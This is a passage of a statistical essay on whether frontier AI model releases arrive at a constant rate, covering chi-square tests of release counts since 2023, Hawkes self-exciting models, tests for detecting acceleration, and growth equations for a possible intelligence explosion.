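Pauses matter more if they happen together. If all four companies stop for the same six weeks, the expected loss is about 1.4 runs, and they may all start again at once, producing an empty period followed by a cluster of runs. A shared pause is a realistic possibility because OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed shared measures for slowing development. The effects of a pause can also outlast it. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which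 could lower its rate of new systems well after January.

OpenAI's September pause was also a response to something one of its own models had done. This makes it feedback in the strict sense, because an existing system delayed its successors, whereas an outside shock such as a chip shortage would have stopped training whatever the existing systems were like. The feedback had the opposite sign from the kind in which AI speeds up AI development.

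## Release dates since 2023 and the test for a constant rate

Release dates are public even when companies keep their training runs secret, so they are the cleanest record for testing whether new systems arrive at a constant rate.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the flagship text and reasoning models released by seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The count runs from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, to 16 July 2026. Models that a company launched on the same day count as one release. Segreto found 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

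### Testing the yearly totals

There were 67 releases in 1,221 days, which is 20.0 a year. If that rate had been constant, each period's expected count would be proportional to its length. Pearson's chi-square statistic measures how far the recorded counts $O_i$ lie from the expected counts $E_i$:

$$X^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Dividing by $E_i$, which is also the variance of a Poisson count, puts all the periods on the same scale.

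| Period | Days | Releases | Expected at a constant rate | Contribution to $X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March to 31 December 2023 | 293 | 8 | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 366 | 12 | 20.1 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 365 | 24 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 January to 16 July 2026 | 197 | 23 | 10.8 | 13.7 |

The test statistic totals 21.8 and has 3 degrees of freedom, because there are four periods and one estimated rate. If the rate were constant, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time and reach 21.8 or more about once in 14,000 times, so we can reject a Poisson process with a constant rate. The window starts and ends on a release, which slightly distorts the count, but leaving out the first and last releases only lowers the statistic to 21.3.

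The test assumes that yearly totals vary as much as Poisson counts. If releases come in clusters and the variance is four times the mean, as in some of the earlier examples, the statistic should be divided by four. That gives 5.5, which is below the threshold, so a process with a constant average rate and strong clustering could produce totals like these. But the rates also rose every year, from about 10 to 12, 24 and 43. If the four rates were in random order, the chance of this would be 1 in 24.

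Epoch AI's list is better documented. It gives each model's release date, company and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The list runs to 13 August 2026, and DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a software vendor's log of new models, extends it to 8 October. The table below counts each day on which one of the same seven companies launched a listed model of any size.

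| Company | 2023, from 14 March | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 8 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Meta | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Moonshot AI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 26 | 41 | 46 |

The chi-square statistic for these totals is 29, so this list also rules out a constant Poisson rate. The 2026 figures are minimums because DemandSphere leaves out some updated versions that Epoch AI would include. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks four later models, all launched by 18 November (Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra). These bring the year's total to at least 50.

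A much broader count shows the same rise. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated tally of releases from ten companies, lists 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 by the end of July 2026.

### New companies and shorter gaps

The seven companies launched 26 models in 2024 and were launching about 60 a year in 2026. Roughly a third of that increase came from xAI and Moonshot AI, which had one listed launch between them in 2024. Another third came from Anthropic, which went from 4 launches a year to about 14. The rest came from the other four companies, which together went from 21 to about 32.

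In Segreto's count of flagships, the average gap between releases shrank at both leading companies, from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 at Anthropic, and from 103 to 52 and 35 at OpenAI. On the broader list, OpenAI's rate increases much less, from 8 launches a year to about 12, partly because the list includes GPT-4o mini and two updates of GPT-4o in 2024, which raise its earlier rate. The chi-square statistic on the broader list is 8.8 for Anthropic and 3.4 for OpenAI, so only Anthropic's exceeds the threshold of 7.8.

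On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton School, argued that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, this should lead companies to ship models and products more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim the next day by counting major releases. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic had 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2 and Meta none. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

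These numbers are too small to show whether the release rate is constant. Suppose Anthropic went from two releases in one year to six in a later year. If its rate had not changed, each of the eight releases would be equally likely to fall in either year, and the later year would get six or more of them 14% of the time.

The count also depends on which models qualify as frontier. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both wrote that Meta had not shipped a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score six points below the record at the time. Whether Meta had stopped releasing frontier models or had just fallen behind depends on how close to the record a model must score to count.

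Google's releases soon complicated the claim that only two companies were speeding up. Segreto found that Google's average gap had widened in the first half of 2026, but Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. This burst is limited evidence of acceleration, because such bursts can also occur at a constant rate. Google had six listed launches between January and mid-August, or about ten a year. A Poisson process with that rate would produce four or more launches in about 4% of seven-week periods, or roughly once every three years.

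Release dates also depend on decisions that have little to do with how quickly a company can build models. Mollick (2026) wrote in *The twilight of the chatbots* that the leading American companies were releasing better models faster than ever, but that government interventions had temporarily stopped access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6.

### Why regular schedules look random together

Even if every company released models on a strict schedule, the industry's releases could look like a Poisson process. Suppose $m$ companies each release a model every $T$ days, and their schedules are independent, with each company's next release equally likely to fall on any of the next $T$ days. In a period of $w$ days, with $w$ shorter than $T$, each company releases one model with probability $w/T$ and none otherwise. The total number of releases is binomial, and with many companies and a period much shorter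 than $T$, it is close to Poisson with mean $mw/T$.

With seven companies, the combined releases match a Poisson process fairly closely. If each company releases a model every 35 days, the average is 1.4 releases a week, and the chance of a week without a release is $0.8^7$, or 21%. For a Poisson process with the same mean, it is 25%. With twenty companies that each release a model every 100 days, the average is still 1.4 a week, and the chance of a week without a release rises to 23%.

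The combined average gap is $T/m$, so doubling the number of companies halves the gap even if none of them gets faster. This is the main reason the industry's average gap of 8 days is so much shorter than any one company's.

Yearly totals vary much less under regular schedules than under a Poisson process. Each of the seven companies releases 10 or 11 models a year, so the total is always between 70 and 77. A Poisson count with the same mean, 73, would have a standard deviation of 8.5. If companies kept to fixed schedules, the large changes in the yearly totals would be even stronger evidence that the rate had changed.

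However, the schedules may not be independent. DemandSphere records that Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models and cut prices on 22 September 2026. If companies time launches to match or pre-empt rivals, weekly counts will vary more than the formula implies.

### Smaller steps and new records

Companies can also raise the number of releases by making each one a smaller improvement. Segreto thinks this explains part of the latest halving of the gap between releases, because companies stopped saving their improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing interim versions, a change they can make only once.

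Gemini 4 Neon, for example, was a small step. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. Some releases reuse an existing model. According to DemandSphere, Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash instead of training a new base, whereas xAI's Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base.

Epoch AI's scores distinguish launches near the frontier from the rest. In the table below, a launch is near the frontier if the company's best new model set a record or scored within a few points of the highest score so far. The first row covers the seven companies above, and the other rows cover every company on the list. The 2026 figures are yearly rates based on launches up to 13 August.

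| Launches | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scored model from the seven companies | 26 | 41 | 53.5 |
| Within 5 points of the record | 17 | 22 | 19.5 |
| Within 3 points of the record | 13 | 14 | 14.6 |
| New record | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

From 2024 to 2026 the overall launch rate doubled, but the rate of launches near the frontier changed little. For the 5-point margin, the chi-square statistic for these three years is 0.7 on 2 degrees of freedom, which is consistent with a constant rate. Most of the additional models launched were further behind the best one.

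The fixed 5-point margin has made the near-frontier test stricter as the frontier has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At these rates, the margin has shrunk from about ten months of progress to about four. A company six months behind the leader would once have counted as near the frontier but now would not, so a steady count may hide some growth in the number of companies that follow the leader closely.

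The records don't depend on a margin. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 kept the highest score for roughly a year, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The list also gives 17 if one counts the change to Claude 3 Opus.

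After GPT-4 lost its lead, leads did not get much shorter. The next eight leaders stayed at the top for an average of 58 days and the eight after them for 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New records raised the best score by an average of 2.7 points in 2024, but by only about 1.8 points in 2025 and 2026.

New records came at a less steady rate in Keenable's index, which takes its benchmark leaders from a different source. The average gap over the latest five records fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Averages of five gaps are noisy, and indexes disagree about which models took the lead. The evidence for a steady rate of real advances is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a rising number of releases.

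### How many arrivals it takes to detect acceleration

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how long an ideal observer would have to watch before recognising an accelerating process. The observer knows the starting rate $q_0$ and sees the exact time of every arrival. After $n$ waiting times, the observer must choose between two possible rates after $k$ arrivals:

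$$q_k=q_0 \quad\text{(constant)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad q_k=q_0e^{k\ell}\quad\text{(accelerating)}$$

In the accelerating case, each arrival multiplies the rate by $e^{\ell}$. This rule comes from a model in which capability raises the arrival rate. Li and colleagues proved that, for small $\ell$, the number of arrivals needed to keep both kinds of error below $\alpha$ is approximately

$$n^*\approx(12z_\alpha^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

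where $z_\alpha$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For 5% error, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and the formula becomes $3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$.

The power of two-thirds comes from adding up the evidence. After $k$ arrivals, acceleration has shortened the expected wait by a fraction of about $k\ell$. A single wait is very noisy, since the standard deviation of an exponential waiting time equals its mean, so it contributes evidence of about $(k\ell)^2$. Over $n$ waits the total is

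$$\sum_{k<n}(k\ell)^2\approx\frac{\ell^2n^3}{3}$$

The square root of this total is the distance between the two hypotheses in standard deviations. The best cut-off lies halfway between them, so an error of $\alpha$ requires half that distance to equal $z_\alpha$. This gives $\ell^2n^3/12=z_\alpha^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

If the starting rate is unknown, the observer has to estimate it from the same arrivals. Only the contrast between earlier and later waits then counts as evidence, and a high rate throughout no longer does. In the sum, $k^2$ becomes $(k-\bar k)^2$, where $\bar k$ is the average of $k$, and the total falls to a quarter. Because the evidence grows with $n^3$, the observer needs $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.59, times as many arrivals to make up for this. Li and colleagues suggest this factor but have not proved it.

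The exact numbers below are theirs, and the last column applies the suggested factor to the approximate formula.

| $\ell$ | Rise in the rate per arrival | Approximate formula | Exact number needed | Suggested number if the starting rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 0.4% | 129 | 130 | 205 |
| 0.037 | 3.8% | 29 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.27 | 31% | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 145% | 3 | 5 | 5 |

An exponential fit to Segreto's tally gives a rate of about 6 releases a year in March 2023 and 46 in July 2026. Over 67 releases, that growth corresponds to an average $\ell$ of about 0.03. For this value, the formula gives 33 arrivals, and the exact number is probably about 35. If the starting rate is unknown, the observer would need about 52. Segreto's 67 releases exceed both numbers, which is consistent with the clear result of the chi-square test.

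Shorter series are much less informative. If the starting rate is unknown, acceleration can be reliably detected in Anthropic's 24 launches on the extended list only if each launch raised the rate by about 10%. For the 17 records since GPT-4, each record would have to raise the rate by about 18%. The steady rate of new records is therefore compatible with a fair amount of acceleration.

The theorem requires $\ell$ to be specified in advance. If $\ell$ can be positive but arbitrarily small, no fixed number of arrivals is enough. The theorem also assumes that acceleration starts with the first arrival and that the observer tests only once. Someone who repeats the test after every new model will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

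### A rising rate without feedback

The rate may rise for an outside reason, such as growing investment, so rejecting a constant rate doesn't show that AI systems speed up their successors. The table compares Segreto's counts with three models. In the second, the rate grows by 80% a year regardless of earlier releases. In the third, each release permanently raises the rate by 3%, and the figures leave out random variation.

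| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 16 July | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded releases | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 | |
| Constant rate | 16.1 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 21.8 |
| Growth with the calendar | 6.6 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth with each release | 7.8 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 0.3 |

The last two models each have two adjustable numbers, a starting rate and a growth rate, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 6.0. Both fit very well. Growth with each release fits better on the shorter list, but growth with the calendar fits better on the extended list of launches to 8 October, with a test statistic of 0.6 against 2.6. Neither list gives a good reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

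Investment alone could easily explain growth of about 80% a year. Epoch AI estimated that investment in the largest training cluster roughly tripled each year. If the release rate were proportional to the square root of investment, it would grow by 73% a year, which also fits Segreto's counts, with a chi-square of 0.9. The square root is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how releases depend on investment.

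A more sensitive test against a constant rate would not solve this problem. The ideal observer in Li and colleagues' theorem can choose only between a constant rate and one that grows with each arrival. If investment had caused the rise, the observer would probably choose the growing rate because it is closer to the truth. SwiftAlerts similarly says that better management, more funding or a decision to ship more often could each make the curve in its own chart steeper.

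When fitted to the extended list, the two models with a rising launch rate make very different predictions for 2027. The model in which the rate grows over time predicts about 107 launches by the seven companies that year. The model in which each launch raises the rate by a fixed percentage, estimated at 1.4%, predicts infinitely many by August, so its formula must fail before then. An ordinary count in 2027 would therefore rule out a fixed 1.4% rise per launch, but not feedback that weakens as the number of launches grows.

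## A model in which each arrival raises the rate for a while

The standard self-exciting model is the Hawkes process, in which each arrival raises the rate and the effect then fades. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes its use for aftershocks, gang retaliation and stock-market trades. In AI, a launch might provoke rivals to respond, or a new model might help engineers finish the next one.

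The rate at time $t$ is a constant base rate $\mu$ plus a contribution from every past arrival:

$$\lambda^*(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\alpha e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}$$

An arrival at time $t_i$ immediately raises the rate by $\alpha$, and the increase then decays exponentially. About 37% of the increase remains after the memory time, $1/\beta$.

Suppose the base rate is 10 systems a year, each arrival raises the rate by 6, and the memory time is one month, so $\beta$ is 12 per year. Just after one arrival, the rate is 16 a year. If nothing else arrives, it falls to 12.2 after one month and 10.3 after three. Three arrivals in quick succession push it to about 28.

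### The branching ratio and the long-run rate

The branching ratio $n$ is the mean number of arrivals that one arrival triggers directly. It equals the total area under the extra rate:

$$n=\int_0^\infty \alpha e^{-\beta s}\,ds=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

In the example it is 6/12, or 0.5. If the process settles down to a long-run rate $R$, base arrivals contribute $\mu$ a year and triggered ones contribute $nR$, so

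$$R=\mu+nR\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R=\frac{\mu}{1-n}$$

With a base rate of 10 a year and a ratio of 0.5, the long-run rate is 20 a year. The 10 base arrivals trigger 5 more on average, those trigger 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20.

Half of the arrivals in this process would not have happened without an earlier arrival, but the process is stationary once it has settled down. New systems can therefore appear at a steady rate even if existing systems help to produce them.

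When $n$ is 1 or more, the equation has no positive solution and the average rate keeps growing. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, gives its value for a process that starts with no past arrivals:

$$m(t)=\mu\,\frac{n e^{\beta(n-1)t}-1}{n-1}\quad(n\neq 1),\qquad m(t)=\mu(1+\beta t)\quad(n=1)$$

The table applies this to a base rate of 10 a year and a memory of one month.

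| Branching ratio | Average rate after 1 year | After 3 years | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 370 | None, grows linearly |
| 1.1 | 265 | 3,926 | None, grows exponentially |

Sornette shows that, with an exponential kernel, the expected number of arrivals in a period $T$ is at most $\mu T e^{n\beta T}$, which is huge for long periods but always finite. Laub and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a process with a ratio above 1 eventually explodes. This is wrong for the exponential kernel if explosion means infinitely many arrivals in a finite time.

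The count can rise for years even when the ratio is below 1, because a process with a long memory settles slowly. With a ratio of 0.9 and a memory of one year, the average rate starts at 10 a year, reaches 33 after three years and slowly approaches 100. But that rise is steepest at the beginning, whereas the release counts since 2023 rose faster in the later years, which a constant base rate with a ratio below 1 doesn't naturally produce.

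### A Hawkes model of AI patents

No published study appears to have fitted a Hawkes process to AI model releases or training runs. The closest is *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026), which studies US patent documents. It uses the US patent office's AI dataset of 7.1 million patents and published applications from 2014 to 2023. In that dataset, a classifier scores documents for eight technology groups: machine learning, evolutionary computing, language, speech, vision, planning and control, knowledge representation, and hardware. The main analysis kept documents with an AI score of at least 0.86.

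In the model, a publication in one group can raise the rate in its own group and in the other seven. Rafe and Das coupled the eight groups to a monthly index of public interest, built from Google searches for 20 terms such as "deepfake" and "ChatGPT". They fitted the model on data up to 2021, used 2022 data to choose between versions, then refitted the chosen version and tested it on 2023 data.

The coupled model's typical error in the forecast counts for 2023 was 471, compared with 532 for a plain Hawkes model. But the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −61 to 167, so the coupled model may be no better. The coupling doesn't explain the improvement, since the error stayed at 471 when Rafe and Das removed the link from patents to public interest. Adding a link in the other direction made the forecasts worse. The coupled model forecast public interest only as well as a simpler regression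 did.

The study provides little evidence of how strongly AI patents trigger one another. Rafe and Das report no branching ratio, and they didn't compare their counts with a model that has a rising base rate and no self-excitation. They also dated patents by publication date. The United States normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so an application published in March can hardly have inspired one published in April. A shared cause is much more likely to explain why they appeared close together.

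The same delay weakens their test for sudden changes in 2022. For each month of that year, they compared the 12 months before it with the 12 months after, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12 as a possible break. Most applications that ChatGPT inspired would have appeared too late to affect this result.

Companies can train a frontier system without patenting anything, and most AI patents don't involve a new frontier system. So even with a reliable branching ratio for patents, we would not know the ratio for new systems.

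### Clusters of releases

Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI released frontier models. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* counts five models in that period and calls the sequence unprecedented. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, also lists GPT-5.1 Codex Max among the models that briefly led the field that November.

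Such a cluster would be likely even if the release rate were constant. At 24 flagship releases a year, Segreto's figure for 2025, a 25-day window has 1.6 releases on average, and a window chosen in advance has about an 8% chance of containing four or more and about a 3% chance of containing five or more. But nobody chose this window in advance, and a year has many overlapping windows. By a standard approximation for the largest cluster in a moving window, the chance that at least one 25-day window in a year has four or more releases is about 93%. For five or more it is about 64%.

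Requiring four different companies makes the cluster rarer. If seven companies release equally often and independently, at least four of them release something in a given 25-day window about 4% of the time. Such a window is still more likely than not to occur at some point in a year.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the releases of 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). If 24 releases a year came at random times of day and night, two would fall within ten minutes of each other in only about 1% of years, or about 5% if companies launched only during some 2,000 working hours a year. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called the two "dueling models". At least one company probably timed its launch with the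 other in mind.

But neither model can have helped to build the other in the few minutes between their launches. At most, one launch changed the date of the other, which was about to happen anyway. In a Hawkes process, by contrast, a triggered arrival adds to the total. If companies only bring launches forward to match their rivals, a quiet period should follow each cluster, and the yearly total should hardly change.

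### What can pass for self-excitation

The timing of rivals' launches affects estimates of the branching ratio even when no launch leads to another. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) simulated data with a true ratio of 0.5 and clustered base arrivals. A standard fit with an exponential kernel, made on the assumption that base arrivals are Poisson, overestimated the ratio by a median of 0.17.

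Seasons can have a similar effect. Companies announce products at annual conferences, and Chinese developers have begun to release models around the Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 in early 2026, and suggests that companies release models at that time because each expects the others to. It also says that several Western releases followed, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those two came out eleven days before Qwen 3.5, so Qwen's release can't have triggered them, but a shared season would explain the cluster in either order.

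A rising trend is probably the largest problem for AI releases. Suppose that releases arrive independently at 10 a year in the first half of a record and 40 a year in the second. The average rate is 25 a year. But most releases fall in the busy half, so the rate around a typical release is

$$\frac{10^2+40^2}{10+40}=34\text{ a year}$$

A model with a constant base rate can represent the busy half only as triggered arrivals. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, simulated Poisson processes whose rate changed in this way and obtained branching ratios close to 1, although the true ratio was 0. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) reports a similar effect in real trading data, where the estimated ratio for one session fell from 0.89 to 0.54 when the base rate could vary more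 freely.

Recording times too coarsely can also create false feedback. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at seven a second, bundled them by the second and then treated the times as accurate to a millisecond. The estimated ratio was 0.86. Release lists usually give only the day, so a fit to them can't show whether one release triggers another within hours. The basic process also doesn't allow simultaneous arrivals, as *Community Detection and Growth Potential Prediction from Patent Citation Networks* (2019) noted when applying it to groups of patents.

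### How a fit could separate the causes

To fit a Hawkes process, one chooses the parameters that make the recorded dates most probable. For $N$ arrivals in a period $T$, this means maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\lambda^*(t_i)-\int_0^T\lambda^*(t)\,dt$$

The fitted model also gives the probability that each arrival was triggered by an earlier one. In the earlier example, the base rate is 10 a year. If a system arrives 10 days after one predecessor and 40 days after another, the more recent predecessor adds 4.3 a year to the rate and the older one adds 1.6, for a total of 15.9. The new arrival therefore has a 63% chance of being a base arrival, a 27% chance of having been triggered by the more recent predecessor and a 10% chance of having been triggered by the older one.

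An analyst can account for trends and seasons by letting the base rate change over the years and rise around known conferences and holidays. Self-excitation is then needed to explain only the remaining clustering. The delays between arrivals provide evidence for it, because triggered arrivals follow earlier ones at characteristic intervals, whereas a busy season raises the rate whether or not anything has just arrived.

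Sornette's method compares four explanations of a burst: no change, a temporary rise in the branching ratio, a temporary rise in the base rate, or both. In simulations where the burst was entirely external, the method wrongly estimated a branching ratio above 1 less than 1% of the time.

The shape of the delay also helps distinguish rivals' timing from technical feedback. A company can move a launch within days, but using a new model to build its successor takes months. The exponential kernel describes technical feedback poorly because its effect is largest immediately after an arrival. Laub, Lee and colleagues point out that a gamma-shaped kernel can represent a delayed effect. One could also give each company its own stream, to see whether its releases follow its rivals' or its own. With seven companies, however, that would require estimating 49 branching ratios from only 67 releases in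 Segreto's list.

The available records are short even for a single ratio. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, uses a calendar of just 29 frontier releases from five companies. If arrivals really come at a constant rate and the memory time is known, the curvature of the likelihood gives the estimated ratio a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta T}}$$

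For Segreto's 40 months, this is 0.22 with a memory of one month and 0.39 with a memory of three months. The number of releases doesn't appear in the formula, because more frequent releases also make the effect of each one harder to see. Counting smaller models would therefore not help much, and estimating a changing base rate from the same dates would increase the uncertainty.

The further the ratio is above 1, the fewer arrivals are needed to show that it exceeds 1. By Sornette's formula, a 50% chance of detecting this requires about 30 arrivals for a ratio of 1.5, 150 for 1.2 and 2,000 for 1.05. These arrivals must all fall within the period when the ratio is high, and the figures are for an analyst who knows when that period began and ended.

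If technical feedback and the investment that a successful model attracts both last about six months, even a long record of release dates can't separate their effects, because both produce more releases after the same delays. Separating them would require knowing how each company used the earlier model and whether its training budget changed.

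## A model in which capability raises the arrival rate

In a Hawkes process, the boost from each arrival fades. In a pure birth process, the rate depends on the number of arrivals so far, so each arrival changes it for good. The simplest example with feedback is the Yule process, in which the rate is proportional to the count:

$$\lambda_n=bn$$

In a Yule process, every member of a population reproduces independently at the same rate $b$. If ten frontier systems exist and each adds 0.5 a year to the arrival rate, new systems arrive at 5 a year, rising to 10 a year once there are twenty. The mean count $m$ satisfies $dm/dt=bm$, so it grows exponentially, from 10 to about 16 after one year and 122 after five.

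However fast this growth becomes, it never explodes, meaning that infinitely many arrivals never occur in a finite time. With $n$ systems, the expected wait for the next one is $1/(bn)$, so going from 10 systems to 20 takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{11}+\cdots+\frac{1}{19}\right)=1.44\text{ years}$$

Going from 100 to 200 takes 1.39 years. The waits are about a tenth as long as those between 10 and 20, but there are ten times as many. Every doubling therefore takes about the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take an infinite amount of time.

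Early luck has a lasting effect because an early arrival helps produce many later ones. With ten initial systems, the standard deviation of the count approaches 32% of its mean.

The Yule process gives every system the same weight, so GPT-3 would still add as much to the rate in 2026 as the newest model. It seems more plausible that the rate depends on how capable the systems are.

### The growth equation

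Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. AI systems would enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce would build better AI systems. According to a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because many copies of an AI system can run at once.

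The equation behind the argument is a version of the economic model of research that Davidson used. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the effective amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures the returns to labour and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, labour is proportional to $A$, and the equation becomes

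$$\frac{dA}{dt}=cA^{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\lambda-\beta$$

with $c$ a constant. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$, which give $\varepsilon=0.39$. When $A$ doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by $2^{1.40}$, or 2.64, and the greater difficulty of new ideas multiplies it by $2^{-1.01}$, or 0.50. Together they raise the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long.

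The returns parameter, $r=\lambda/\beta$, compares the two effects. If $r$ is above 1, percentage growth speeds up. If it equals 1, the effects cancel and growth is exponential. If it is below 1, percentage growth slows down.

With the central estimates $r$ is 1.39, but this depends heavily on $\lambda$. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, the economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation with $\lambda$ no higher than 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. With $\lambda=1$ and the same $\beta$, $r$ would be 0.99. (Ord writes $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which passes 1 at the same point.)

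For $r$ above 1, the solution is

$$A(t)=A_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T^*}\right)^{-1/\varepsilon},\qquad T^*=\frac{1}{\varepsilon cA_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

which reaches infinity at time $T^*$. Chan and colleagues treat this date as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. An earlier curve of this kind described world population. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted it to two thousand years of data, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. When Li and colleagues wrote, a month before that date, the population was still finite.

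### The Good process

The growth equation gives a single date. To see how chance affects that date, Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements, which they call ideas. When capability is $A$, the wait for the next idea is exponentially distributed with rate $\kappa A^{\varepsilon}$, and the idea multiplies $A$ by $1+h$. They call this a Good process, after the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965.

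Each idea multiplies the rate by the same factor, $(1+h)^{\varepsilon}$. After $k$ ideas the rate is therefore

$$q_k=q_0e^{k\ell},\qquad \ell=\varepsilon\ln(1+h)$$

When $\ell$ is positive, this is the accelerating process that the ideal observer of release dates had to distinguish from one with a constant rate. If the ideas are very small and frequent, the random path stays close to the smooth curve.

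Li and colleagues count ideas. Treating each idea as a newly trained system also assumes that every system raises research output as soon as it is finished, and that the waits between systems are exponentially distributed. Exponential waits fit a single company as badly here as they do in a Poisson process.

A system more likely combines many ideas. If each system takes ten ideas, and ideas arrive at a roughly constant rate, systems arrive much more regularly than ideas do. The standard deviation of the gaps between systems is then about 32% of their mean, compared with 100% for exponential waits. Li and colleagues point out that grouping ideas in this way generally doesn't produce another Good process.

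Ideas are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. One could count 722, 719 or 372 ideas, and improvements to AI systems are hard to count for the same reason.

Even from a perfect list of arrival times, we could infer only $\ell$, not $\varepsilon$ and $h$ separately. For example, the growth-with-each-release model fitted to Segreto's counts is a Good process in which each release raises the rate by 3%. This 3% rise is consistent with $\varepsilon=0.04$ if each release doubles capability, and with $\varepsilon=0.31$ if each release increases capability by 10%.

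The exponent $\varepsilon$ also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If $B=A^2$, every doubling of $A$ is a quadrupling of $B$, so the exponent for $B$ is half as large, even though the arrivals come at exactly the same times. Ord notes that nobody knows which numerical scale for intelligence is the right one. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore means little without a definition of $A$, while $\ell$ doesn't depend on the scale.

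### When the process explodes

Ord describes a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, from 1985. Suppose that AI systems do the research needed to double computing speed, and that the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The total is

$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4\text{ years}$$

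and infinitely many doublings fit into it.

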